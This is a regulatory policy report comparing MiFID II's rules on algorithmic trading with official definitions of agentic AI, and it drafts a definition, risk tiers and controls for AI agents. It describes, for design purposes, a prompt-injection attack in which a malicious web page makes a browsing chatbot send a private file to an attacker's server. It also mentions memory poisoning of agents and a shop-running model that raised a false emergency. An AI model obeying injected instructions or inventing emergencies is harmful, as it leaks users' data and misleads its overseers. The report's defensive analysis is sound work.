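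The critique has become milder over time. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl) called the existing safeguards obsolete. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) argued that the AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems might be better than MiFID II's duties for algorithmic traders. The 2026 article would keep MiFID II's categories of regulated activity and add a scale of risk. A system's place on the scale would depend on who could be harmed, how complex the system is and how severe the harm could be. Severity would depend on capabilities such as speed and predictive power, and on the range of decisions the system may take. Capability would therefore help determine how strict a firm's duties are, but not whether they apply.

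ESMA's guidance on accumulated small changes and retraining answers part of the objection about testing. A firm that followed it could not ignore gradual drift just because each step was small. But the guidance is not binding, and it works only if someone notices the changes.

Retesting a language-model agent only after changes is also not enough, because the agent may behave differently next week even if nobody has modified it. The model itself usually stays the same while the agent works, but its input changes with every news story and account balance. Adoni describes recent real-money contests in which leading models made very different decisions when given the same instructions, and most lost money. One successful test of "reduce my risk this week" would prove little. A firm would have to repeat the test many times, in different market conditions, and measure how often the agent did something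 unacceptable.

Other duties depend much less on stability. A ceiling on order value blocks an oversized order whether or not anyone can explain it, and a kill switch can stop a learning system as well as a timer. Azzutti's critique is therefore weaker for erroneous orders than for manipulation, which can consist of many small orders that each pass the controls.

ESMA goes further on opacity than the text of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It also expects supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments. If Azzutti is right that even developers cannot understand some of their systems, firms could meet ESMA's expectation of explainability only by not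 using those systems.

### The case for a "MiFID III"

Ghetti and colleagues want lawmakers to make such expectations legally binding. They argue that ESMA's guidance on AI is imprecise and unenforceable, and that MiFID II has no binding rules on model design, data governance, explainability or traceability. Their proposed "MiFID III" would add requirements for governance, testing, traceability and oversight of AI used to assess whether an investment suits a client.

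Ghetti and colleagues consider whether the EU should add investment services to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but reject the idea as too blunt. The AI Act regulates how companies build and deploy systems, while MiFID II regulates how firms treat clients and markets. They already see tension between the two approaches and expect a longer high-risk list to make it worse.

The proposal is more persuasive for investment advice than for algorithmic trading, where RTS 6 already imposes binding duties on testing, records and controls. Because RTS 6 is a delegated regulation, an amendment to it could cover retraining and drift without a new directive. The retail agent is a stronger reason to reopen the directive, because Article 17 addresses investment firms and lawmakers would probably have to change it to make an agent's supplier share the duties. Stricter testing rules would not help the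 customer in the example if nobody had to do the tests.

### When many agents react together

Breeden raised the risk that agents could amplify market swings if they respond in similar ways to the same event. Even well-tested agents can create this risk. Suppose 50,000 customers of several brokers ask for less risk in the same week, and each agent sells €7,200 of the same share. Together they sell €360 million, though no single order comes near a limit. The agents may well behave alike, since Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections allow Anthropic's Claude.

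The definition of algorithmic trading applies to individual systems, and most of the duties attached to it apply to individual firms. Without proposing a rule, Breeden suggested researching whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Breeden also said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a person to be involved in every action an agent takes is probably unrealistic. This supports ESMA's refusal to treat a trader's approval as decisive. If approval took a system out of scope, firms would have a reason to keep the approval step even if people could no longer perform it properly.

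Gong also argues that agents' effects on markets depend less on the intelligence of the models alone than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. That favours structural rules, but the relevant structure includes how many agents share a model and how closely their decisions are tied to execution. An official could not learn this by inspecting one agent. Gong's evidence is limited because the argument rests on a simplified market model, which the paper's exploratory data do not validate. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features of agents could lead to herding.

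## How laws and official guidance now define agentic AI

MiFID II doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers an agent that trades, because the agent's software sets the terms of an order. Most laws outside finance also cover agents through broader categories that lawmakers wrote for AI in general. Nearly all the texts that describe agents are guidance, and they disagree about which feature makes a system agentic.

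### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider this deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems and its drafters did not want to rewrite the definition whenever the architecture changed.

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The invoice agent from the first section easily qualifies because it infers from an email and a ledger that a bill is due, takes several steps without help, and changes something outside itself by making a payment.

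But a chatbot that drafts a letter to the supplier and a model that scores loan applications also qualify as AI systems under the Act. The Act doesn't specify how much autonomy a system needs, so the phrase "varying levels" doesn't distinguish agents from other AI systems. The drafters didn't need that distinction because they wanted all of these systems in scope.

The Act then separates systems mostly by purpose, so it can treat two agents differently even if they have the same loop and most of the same tools. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that reads invoices and triggers payments generally is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

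Providers of general-purpose models also have extra duties if they trained the model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or if the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. This capability threshold applies to the model regardless of what people build around it, so a small model stays below it even if it can delete a company's database.

Osmond and Jego argue that the Act's distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a business turns a freely downloadable model into an agent. But they describe the provider as the creator of the underlying model, and the Act also has providers of systems, which partly answers their objection. As Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, and each can have a different provider. The business would probably be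 the agent's provider, and also its deployer if it uses the agent itself. The objection is stronger when three companies supply the model, the scaffold and the tools, because each may have contributed to a harmful action.

Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or autonomous tool use, and that the Act's help desk described its own considerations on agents as "only preliminary". The technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements address some features of agents. The draft on risk management requires providers to take a system's level of autonomy into account, and the draft on cybersecurity identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. The Future Society, a non-profit, nonetheless concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

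Autonomy and tools can therefore affect what a provider has to do under the AI Act, but not whether the Act applies. Complexity can similarly affect what an investment firm has to do under RTS 6.

### What the guidance turns on

Several public bodies have described agentic AI in non-binding texts. Two EU bodies emphasise the number of agents. According to Osmond and Jego, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents, and calls a single agent an "AI agent". Nannini and colleagues summarise the same description as systems that pursue goals with limited human interaction, without requiring several agents. A 2025 European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape is more explicit, and calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs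 a specific subtask".

Other bodies mention tools. New Zealand's business ministry describes a system that performs tasks for a user "by designing its workflow and using available tools". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, acknowledges that agentic AI has no legal definition, but describes it as systems that combine large language models with other tools and can plan, reason, act and learn. The government of New South Wales goes further on learning, describing an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning".

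Singapore's 2020 framework for AI governance classifies AI systems by the role people play. In its "human-out-of-the-loop" category, there is "no human oversight over the execution of decisions" and people cannot override them. The framework predates the common use of language-model agents, and Singapore issued a separate one for agentic AI in 2026.

The table applies these descriptions to the invoice agent, assuming it uses one model, keeps no memory between tasks and needs an employee's approval to pay.

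| Text | What it turns on | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Inference, with some autonomy | In, as an AI system |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, as Osmond and Jego read it | Coordination of several agents | Out, though still an "AI agent" |
| European Commission report | Several agents sharing a task | Out |
| New Zealand | Designing a workflow and using tools | In |
| ICO | A language model with tools that plans, acts and learns | In, unless learning is essential |
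| New South Wales | Pursuing a goal and learning continuously | Out, if read literally |
| Singapore, 2020 category | Absence of human oversight | Out |

These differences do little harm in guidance, because a company can follow sensible advice about agents however its software is classified, but in a statute they would create loopholes. A company could fall outside the Commission's definition by giving all the subtasks to one model, and outside Singapore's by adding an approval button that people click without thinking.

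According to Nannini and colleagues, the OECD's February 2026 paper matched the features in existing descriptions of agentic AI to the OECD's general definition of an AI system, which closely resembles the AI Act's, and avoided drawing a new boundary. It recommended distinguishing agentic systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. These criteria are useful for deciding how strict a duty should be, but all four are matters of degree or kind, so a court could not use them to decide whether a system is an agent.

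### Osmond and Jego's case for the loop

Osmond and Jego think most of these texts describe the wrong thing. They compared eleven frameworks with the documentation of six agent developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They recorded a technical gap wherever a framework departed from what they took to be the developers' consensus, and grouped the gaps into four recurring errors.

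The sample is more mixed than the paper's references to regulatory instruments suggest. Only the EU AI Act is a statute. One entry is a working paper about AI that follows treaties, and another is a Bank of Singapore press release about a tool that writes reports on where clients' wealth came from. Most of these texts were not written to determine who has legal duties, so it is a little unfair to fault them for not doing so. The survey is more useful as a warning about wording that lawmakers might copy.

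The most common alleged error is anthropomorphism. Official texts describe agents as reasoning, judging and deciding, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text and ordinary software acts on it. Osmond and Jego fear that a regulator who accepts this language will examine a system's supposed judgement and neglect its permissions. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that agentic AI might find new uses for personal data on its own. Osmond and Jego reply that it could do so only if a developer gave it too much access.

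This is good advice about where to look, but they overstate how firmly developers control an agent. In criticising the ICO, they say that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the available tools strictly limit what an agent does. Yet they criticise the treaty paper for relying on a model's own text to stop it from taking illegal actions, because the model may generate the wrong text. A system prompt has the same weakness, because it is only input to the model, which may still request a payment that the prompt forbids. The scaffold can refuse to execute that payment.

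Their criticism of definitions that require several agents is stronger, because the number of models reflects at most how a developer divided the work. A single model with permission to alter a database, and therefore to destroy it, can do more damage than a group of models that only exchange messages with each other.

Osmond and Jego also consider it a mistake to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that arrangements between people and AI "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual", and the AI Act refers to "varying levels" of autonomy. Osmond and Jego treat autonomy as binary, and worry that on a single scale a chatbot and an agent would differ only in how closely a person watches them.

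But a law can use both ideas, as MiFID II does with its high-frequency tier. A law on agents could cover every system that runs in a loop with tools and impose stricter duties on those that run longer without approval. Nannini and colleagues likewise describe agents as sharing a set of functions but varying in autonomy, from those that need confirmation for every action to those that need none. Because the AI Act aims to cover all AI systems, it does not single out agents, and deleting the word "levels" would not change that.

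The last error concerns learning and memory. Most deployed agents use a model whose internal numbers no longer change. The "memory" advertised in brochures is usually stored text that the scaffold retrieves and adds to the model's input. Osmond and Jego object that rules based on "learning" could force a company to recertify a system that has not changed.

That is true of the model, but they insist elsewhere that an agent is more than its model. Suppose the invoice agent reads a fraudulent email and saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. Next month the agent pays the fraudster, although nobody has retrained the model. The agent's behaviour has changed because its stored text has changed. Under ESMA's approach to trading algorithms, anything that may alter behaviour can be a material change, so a supervisor who applied that approach here would want to know about this one. It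 would be better to replace "learns" with a reference to stored information that affects later actions.

Osmond and Jego blame the errors mainly on a lack of engineers among the drafters. This is hard to believe of NIST, a technical agency. It is also hard to reconcile with their own evidence. The Commission report describes agentic AI as able to "set goals, plan, and execute tasks", and Google Cloud's documentation, which is part of the standard they judge by, uses the same words. Some of the language they object to therefore evidently comes from the industry. They partly acknowledge this when they note that developers' product communications spread such terms.

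Their proposed definition also uses "perceiving" and "planning", two of the words they criticised in the New South Wales guidance. In their wording, an agentic system works towards its goals by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", with the help of tools, outside systems and other agents. They could defend "planning" as engineers' shorthand for generating a list of steps, but the regulators could defend it the same way.

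The definition is also difficult to apply in practice. It requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", which is a matter of degree, like the "limited" intervention in MiFID II that the Commission and then ESMA had to explain. It omits the loop, which is central to the rest of the paper. It also describes the system as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this would exclude an agent that has no guardrails or breaks through them, which is the agent a regulator would worry about most. Developers' documentation describes how products are supposed to work, so it is a poor model for a law about what happens when products don't work as intended.

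The paper's description of the loop would be a better starting point than its definition, because an official can check code and logs for a loop without deciding whether the system reasons. The next section tests a draft definition based on the loop.

Such a definition would also reconcile two claims in the paper that seem to conflict. Osmond and Jego tell the AI Act's drafters that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable, but they tell the ICO that permissions determine what it can do. These can both be true if the agent's exact sequence of actions is unpredictable but the kinds of action it can take are known in advance. The developer of the invoice agent can't predict which emails it will open, but does know that it can make payments.

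### Nannini and colleagues' inventory

Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share one pattern, in which a language model calls tools in a loop. They argue, roughly, that this pattern cannot help a regulator tell one agent from another. An agent's legal position in the EU therefore depends on the domain in which it operates, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect.

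The paper sorts agents into nine categories and lists the actions, connected systems and laws relevant to each. A recruitment agent reads applicants' CVs, ranks them, arranges interviews and drafts rejections. A sales agent assesses potential customers, drafts personal messages and arranges meetings. The two could be almost identical as software, but the recruitment agent is high-risk under the AI Act, and EU data protection law restricts automated decisions about people. The sales agent is mainly subject to transparency duties and rules on profiling and electronic marketing. A definition based on the loop would treat the two alike, although the recruitment agent can keep someone from getting a job.

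Changing one of an agent's actions can also bring it under another law. If a coding agent's work ends up in a product with digital elements, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply. A finance agent that moves from paying invoices to giving investment advice may come under MiFID II. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and that classifying its architecture is far less important.

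This is convincing advice for a company in the EU. The AI Act already applies to the agent as an AI system, and other laws cover many of the things it might do, so the company gains little from knowing whether the system is officially an "agent". In a country without a general AI law, an inventory might show that an agent can send messages and spend money, but not that anyone has a duty to limit or record what it does. Deciding which companies must prepare an inventory would also require some kind of definition.

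Being "exhaustive" is also difficult, because a provider cannot list in advance every action of an agent that has a web browser or can run its own code. The provider could instead list accounts, permissions and spending limits, which is closer to how a trading firm sets limits on an algorithm whose individual orders it can't predict.

Nannini and colleagues also provide some evidence for a common category. They identify four problems that agents raise in general: keeping permissions to a minimum through controls outside the model, preventing an agent from evading human oversight, keeping people informed when an action passes through several parties, and tracing changes in behaviour after deployment. All four arise from letting a model act repeatedly through tools, whether it is used for recruitment or accounting. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy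 the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace changes in its behaviour.

The disagreement is therefore about whether some duties should apply to agents in every domain. If so, a structural definition could identify who has to keep logs, enforce permissions and provide a way to stop the system, and an inventory could determine what more a recruitment agent needs. The structural category adds little if the necessary duties vary entirely with the domain. MiFID II could leave this question open because it was written for systems that all sent orders to a market.

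### A US bill that lists dangerous traits

A bill in the US Congress relies almost entirely on capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders's office says it aims to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The EU AI Act uses the same number, but to impose extra duties rather than a pause.

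A capability test can depend heavily on one word, as the definition of superintelligence shows. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A system exactly as capable as people would meet only the earlier definition. Officials would also need to know whether to compare a system with an average person or an expert, and on which tasks.

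Both versions have an alternative test for systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. No regulator could wait to observe that behaviour, so the bill also covers earlier signs, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". This means anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits, including for internal use. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason adds that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

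One trait is enough to meet the definition, just as one order parameter is enough under MiFID II. An official can find out what set an order's price or time. To apply the first trait, however, the official would have to measure how much a system speeds up research and then decide whether that counts as "greatly".

Reason objects that the list would outlaw systems already in use, and cites the sponsors' own press release. In it, the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts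 as "greatly" is debatable, but the list does not apply that qualifier to "automate".

A sponsor could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, and that current models automate only parts. The bill's text permits that reading, though the press release makes it harder to defend. Sanders might also accept the objection but not see it as a problem, since he has said of the race to build advanced AI that "you hit the brakes". But the bill separately provides for a temporary pause, after which companies could build advanced systems under a federal charter. If the leading models already display a forbidden trait, the department would have few advanced systems left to charter.

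Reason's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm, is less persuasive, because preventive rules generally work that way. RTS 6, for example, requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before it has caused any losses. MiFID II's definition can cover even a simple timer because the firm that runs the timer only has to test, limit and monitor it. But a definition that leads to prohibition and prison has to be much narrower, and "could lead to" is very broad.

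At least one warning sign in the bill is closer to a structural criterion. Stan reports that the official summary names a system's ability to change its own functions. An official could test for this by checking whether an agent has permission to edit its own code or instructions. This would not measure intelligence, since a modest coding agent that can rewrite its own settings file would arguably qualify, while a far more capable model without that permission might not.

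Cappelletti notes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A drafter could try defining the ban by structure, for example by prohibiting any loop in which a system trains its own successor without a person approving each round. Inspectors could check code and training records for such a loop, but they would then face ESMA's question of how much a person's approval should count.

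## A MiFID-style definition of agentic AI, tested on example systems

No legislature has proposed the definition below. It is this report's own construction, and it follows Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II as closely as it can, with an action in place of the trading order:

> A system is agentic if a model's output automatically determines individual parameters of actions on outside systems, such as whether to act, which tool to use, what inputs to give it, when to act, or what to do next, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes systems that only pass on, confirm or record actions whose parameters a person or fixed code has set.

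A law built on this wording would also have to define three terms:

- A *model* is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules that a person wrote.
- An *action* is an operation that software carries out and that changes data, money or access rights outside the model and its scaffold, or sends information to a destination that the model's output has selected.
- The *operator*, who has the legal duties, is whoever runs the scaffold.

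Most of the parameters have a direct equivalent in MiFID II. "With what inputs" replaces price and quantity, and "what to do next" replaces the handling of an order after submission. "Which tool" is new, because a trading algorithm only sends, changes or cancels orders.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The draft definition depends only on solution autonomy. A customer may think hard about what to ask a shopping agent for, but the agent still chooses the shop, the product and when to pay.

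The definition keeps MiFID II's phrase about human intervention and adopts ESMA's reading, under which a system stays in scope even if a person approves the finished action. It leaves out Article 18's "pre-determined parameters", which would let the operator of a vaguely instructed agent argue that no parameters had been set in advance.

The draft departs most from MiFID II in using the word "model". MiFID II can refer to any computer algorithm because it applies only to trading in financial instruments. A law that covered every algorithm acting on any outside system would include heating timers, standing orders at a bank and most business software. The draft is not limited to one activity, so it has to limit the technology instead.

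### Seven systems

| System | What the model's output determines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot without tools | The text of its answer | Out |
| A chatbot with read-only search through one fixed search service | The search terms | Out |
| An invoice pipeline in which a model extracts the payee, amount and due date, and fixed code makes the payment | The inputs to the payment | In |
| A coding agent whose user approves each command | Every command the user sees | In |
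| The same coding agent with approvals switched off | Every command, and when it runs | In |
| A shopping agent that can visit any online shop and pay by card | The shop, the product, the price and the time | In |
| A rule-based script that retries a failed payment every hour, up to five times | Nothing, because there is no model | Out |

A chatbot without tools is easy to classify unless its user pastes its answers into a command line. A trader who copies a computer's orders by hand is probably trading algorithmically under ESMA's test, but not under the CFTC's 2015 proposal. The draft follows the CFTC here, because it counts something as an action only if software carries it out based on the model's output. An investment firm can compare its model's output with its own traders' orders, but the company behind a public chatbot cannot know what its users type elsewhere. An employer could exploit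 the software requirement by having staff paste in the commands, though that would be slow.

The draft leaves out read-only search, which matches MiFID II's treatment of software that only informs a trader. If every tool call counted as an action, even a chatbot that looks up the weather would be in scope. But a tool that only reads data can still send information out. If a chatbot can open any web address, instructions on a malicious page could make it open an address on the attacker's server with the contents of a private file added at the end, and the server would record the file. The draft therefore counts sending information to a destination that the model selects as an action. A chatbot with a general browsing tool is in scope, even if its user only uses it to read, while a chatbot limited to one search service is not.

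An official could check this from network settings. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, includes a network rule naming the host an agent may connect to.

The invoice pipeline would be agentic under a MiFID-style test because the model's reading of the document determines the payment amount. One parameter is enough, as it is for a timer that slices orders. If the model misses a decimal point, a bill for €1,250.00 becomes a payment of €125,000. Many engineers would not call the pipeline an agent, and it would not be agentic on Osmond and Jego's account because it runs the same steps every time and has no loop.

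The company could make the pipeline much safer by having the code take only an invoice number from the model and look up the payee and amount in the company's own records. The worst mistake would then be to pay the wrong genuine bill. The definition would still cover the system, because the model would still determine which bill to pay. Whether this makes the draft too broad depends on the duties attached to it. A payment ceiling and a log are reasonable for any system that spends money, but a requirement to test long sequences of decisions would be pointless for software that makes only one decision.

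A drafter could exclude the pipeline by requiring a loop. The requirement would have to specify feedback, meaning that the model receives the result of one action and its output then determines the next. Otherwise a developer could avoid the definition by replacing an open-ended loop with a program that calls the model exactly twenty times.

Both coding agents meet the definition because the model writes the commands in both. *Agentao* (2026), a description of software for running agents, shows that the technical difference between them is small. For each proposed tool call, a function returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny", depending on the tool, its inputs, the current state and the active policy. Switching off approvals mostly turns "prompt" into "allow". If approval took a system out of scope, a developer could repeatedly move the same product in and out of the law's scope by changing that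 setting.

Approving each command may also give a developer less control than it seems to, because one command can run a script containing a thousand operations. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's parameters, when they override a soft block. The equivalent for a coding agent would be requiring the developer to type the database's name before the agent deletes it.

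The word "model" in the draft definition excludes the retry script on its own, leaving it to whatever rules govern payments. If a bank's confirmations get lost, the script might pay a €400 bill again every hour until it has sent an extra €2,000. MiFID II covers the trading equivalent, since ESMA (2022) counts software that automatically redirects the unexecuted part of an order. The draft does cover the script as part of a larger system. If the script retries payments that a shopping agent has initiated, it no longer passes on only what a person or fixed code has set.

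### What carries over from trading

The trigger still depends on a system's actions. The system must include a model, but how capable the model is doesn't matter. The definition therefore covers a small model that reads invoices but excludes even the most powerful chatbot if it has no tools. Whether it makes sense to ignore capability when defining agentic AI is partly an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

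The named exclusions also carry over, and they will probably come under the same pressure as MiFID II's exclusion for routers. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay on what finance can teach about AI agents, predicts that many systems will start as assistants and "slowly collect powers" as someone adds a plugin, someone else connects a database, and eventually someone automates the final click. Under the draft, such an assistant becomes agentic at an identifiable moment, when its operator connects the first tool that can act. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a way to notice later changes. The gateway between agent and tools stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each tool's description when someone approves it. This could serve the same purpose as RTS 6's record of material changes.

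Many of the controls also have counterparts:

| Trading control | Counterpart for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Spending limit on a card or payment tool | Most actions have no price |
| Price collar | Highest price the agent may accept for an item | The same |
| Message limit | Cap on tool calls per agent, tool or session | Harmless and harmful calls count equally |
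| Throttle on repeated executions | Automatic stop after a set number of repeats | The agent may vary each call slightly |
| Hard and soft blocks | Refusal of a call, or a request for confirmation | Someone must write a rule for every tool |
| Kill switch | Stopping the loop and withdrawing passwords and access keys | Completed actions remain |
| Testing before deployment | Trial runs on a copy of the live system | Stored memory can change later behaviour |
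| The trading venue's own check | A payment network's check | No outside party sees most actions |

A kill switch can't undo completed actions, whether they are trades or emails. RTS 6 requires only that a firm be able to cancel its *unexecuted* orders. But a firm that has bought too many shares can sell them at the market price and take a loss, whereas a company that has emailed out its customers' medical records has no comparable way to reverse the mistake.

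Stopping an agent also takes more preparation. As meelod points out, the operator needs to know where the agent is running, which tools it can call, what credentials it holds, what it has already changed and which other systems to freeze. RTS 6 has a similar but simpler requirement that firms be able to trace each order to its source.

Testing carries over least well, because stored text can change an agent's behaviour after it has passed its tests, as happened when the invoice agent saved a fraudster's bank details. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, adds that such memory can be corrupted without triggering any risk control. The operator would have to treat stored memory as part of the system under test, and either clear it regularly or check what goes into it.

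### A stricter tier without message rates

MiFID II's high-frequency tier requires fast infrastructure, no human intervention in individual orders, and a high message rate. An upper tier for agents could copy the condition on human intervention almost word for word, replacing orders with actions. Instead of fast infrastructure, it could require open-ended tools, such as a web browser or a tool that runs code, because these let an agent reach systems that nobody listed in advance. An official can check both conditions in the agent's settings.

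The message rate is harder to replace. Tool calls per hour are easy to count, but one agent may file 300 harmless notes in an hour while another deletes a database with a single call. Trading firms can also ask a venue for an estimate of their message rate, whereas often only the operator has a complete log of an agent's calls. The number of actions since a person last checked would be a better measure, but if the limit were ten, developers would add a pop-up at every ninth action to stay under it.

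The amount of money at stake would be a good measure for payments but useless for most other actions. Irreversibility comes closest to the harm itself, but a test based on it would also cover an assistant that sends meeting invitations, because recipients have already read them by the time anyone objects.

Feedback is probably the best substitute. It is a yes-or-no condition and separates a system that makes one decision from a system in which each result leads to another decision. An agent would then enter the upper tier if it had an open-ended tool, nobody approved its individual actions, and the results went back to the model. The coding agent without approvals meets all three conditions. With approvals, it stays in the lower tier, along with the invoice pipeline. The shopping agent is in the upper tier if it uses a browser and buys without asking.

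Because users can change an agent's settings, the tier should depend on the most permissive setting the operator allows. A company that lets developers switch off approvals would be in the upper tier even if none of them do, while one that locks approvals on would stay in the lower tier. The extra duty in the upper tier could be to keep detailed records, as high-frequency traders must.

This tier would miss an agent whose only tool transfers cryptocurrency, because that tool is not open-ended, even though the agent could empty an account in seconds. Adding a list of dangerous narrow tools would close this gap, but someone would have to keep the list up to date. The tier would also cover many systems, since it would include any coding agent that runs commands unattended. That is tolerable if the extra duty is to keep records, but much less so if it is to obtain a licence.

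### The missing unit

Trading controls work as well as they do partly because every order has a size. Suppose a firm limits each order to €50,000 and disables its algorithm after 20 repeated executions. If the algorithm malfunctions and keeps buying, the most it can spend before a member of staff has to switch it back on is

20 × €50,000 = €1,000,000.

The firm cannot lose more than that on the purchases, and if the price falls by 10% before it sells the shares, it loses €100,000. Selling borrowed shares is riskier because the price can rise without limit, but the firm still knows how large the position is. With ten such algorithms, the exposure could reach €10 million. RTS 6 therefore also provides, where appropriate, for controls on the whole firm's exposure, and every order sent to a venue counts towards the pre-trade limits immediately.

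In general, the exposure is at most *n* × *v*, where *n* is the number of actions and *v* is the largest value one action can have. An operator can limit *n* for any agent, but limiting *v* is harder.

For a shopping agent with a card, *v* exists. If the card allows €100 per purchase and the agent may buy three things a day, it can spend at most €300 a day. But if an email agent may send 20 messages a day of up to 5 megabytes each, one message could carry a list of 100,000 customers, at 50 bytes a name, and another could accept a supplier's €3 million offer in a single line. Capping the number and size of messages therefore doesn't cap the harm. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in material that the agent reads. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, warns that a single injected instruction can trigger mass outreach, data deletion or misuse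 of credentials.

A shell command, a typed instruction to a computer's operating system, has the same problem. The command to delete a folder is equally long whether the folder contains an abandoned draft or the only copy of a company's accounts. Its consequences depend on what is in the folder and whether anyone has a backup, and neither appears in the command.

One agent can have both kinds of tool. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The financial damage was trivial, presumably because the business had little stock and money to lose. But in the first trial Claude also tried to contact Anthropic's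 security team about a nonexistent emergency, and a spending limit would not have affected that.

The contrast with finance is limited, because trading has no universal unit either. RTS 6 requires position limits for derivatives in "units that are appropriate to the types of financial instruments involved". Agents might also need several units, such as euros for payments, recipients for messages and records for database changes.

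*AEGIS* (2026), a system for preventing agents from using too many resources, attempts something like this. A language model first works out what the inputs to each tool mean. When an agent calls a tool, the software converts those inputs into standard terms, compares them with a threshold and rejects requests above it. If nobody has mapped a tool's inputs to those terms, its requests skip this check and count as outside the policy's scope. A legal requirement would have to block any tool without a limit. Even then, the number of recipients would be a poor indicator of whether an email contained a secret.

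When an action has no maximum loss, operators can sometimes create one by limiting the agent's surroundings instead of the action. Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of the company's files, and the company backs up that copy every hour. If the agent deletes everything, ten developers lose at most an hour's work each. At €100 an hour, that is €1,000, plus the time needed to restore the files. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends offering a "propose" version of every tool that acts, so that most changes go through a system that keeps a history and can reverse them. This works for files and software settings but not for secrets, because restoring a file does not undo the disclosure of its contents.

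The unit is therefore missing for only some actions. In meelod's view, finance supplies "a discipline of questions" for AI governance, not a template, and the question here is whether the operator can calculate an action's worst case. If so, the law can require a ceiling; otherwise, it can require approval, a reversible environment or a ban on connecting the tool.

### The missing gate

A share order has to pass a check that the trader's firm does not control. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run their own price collars and limits on order value and volume, and to set the value limit separately for each instrument. Wiener Börse's *pre trade controls* describes the same arrangement at the Vienna exchange, which checks every order automatically before it enters the order book. Investment firms are not allowed to rely on these checks alone,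 but if a firm's own limit fails, the venue's limit may still stop the order.

An agent's actions have no such common route. A payment goes through a bank, an email through a mail server, and a shell command may never leave the computer. Nobody outside the operator's organisation can refuse all of them.

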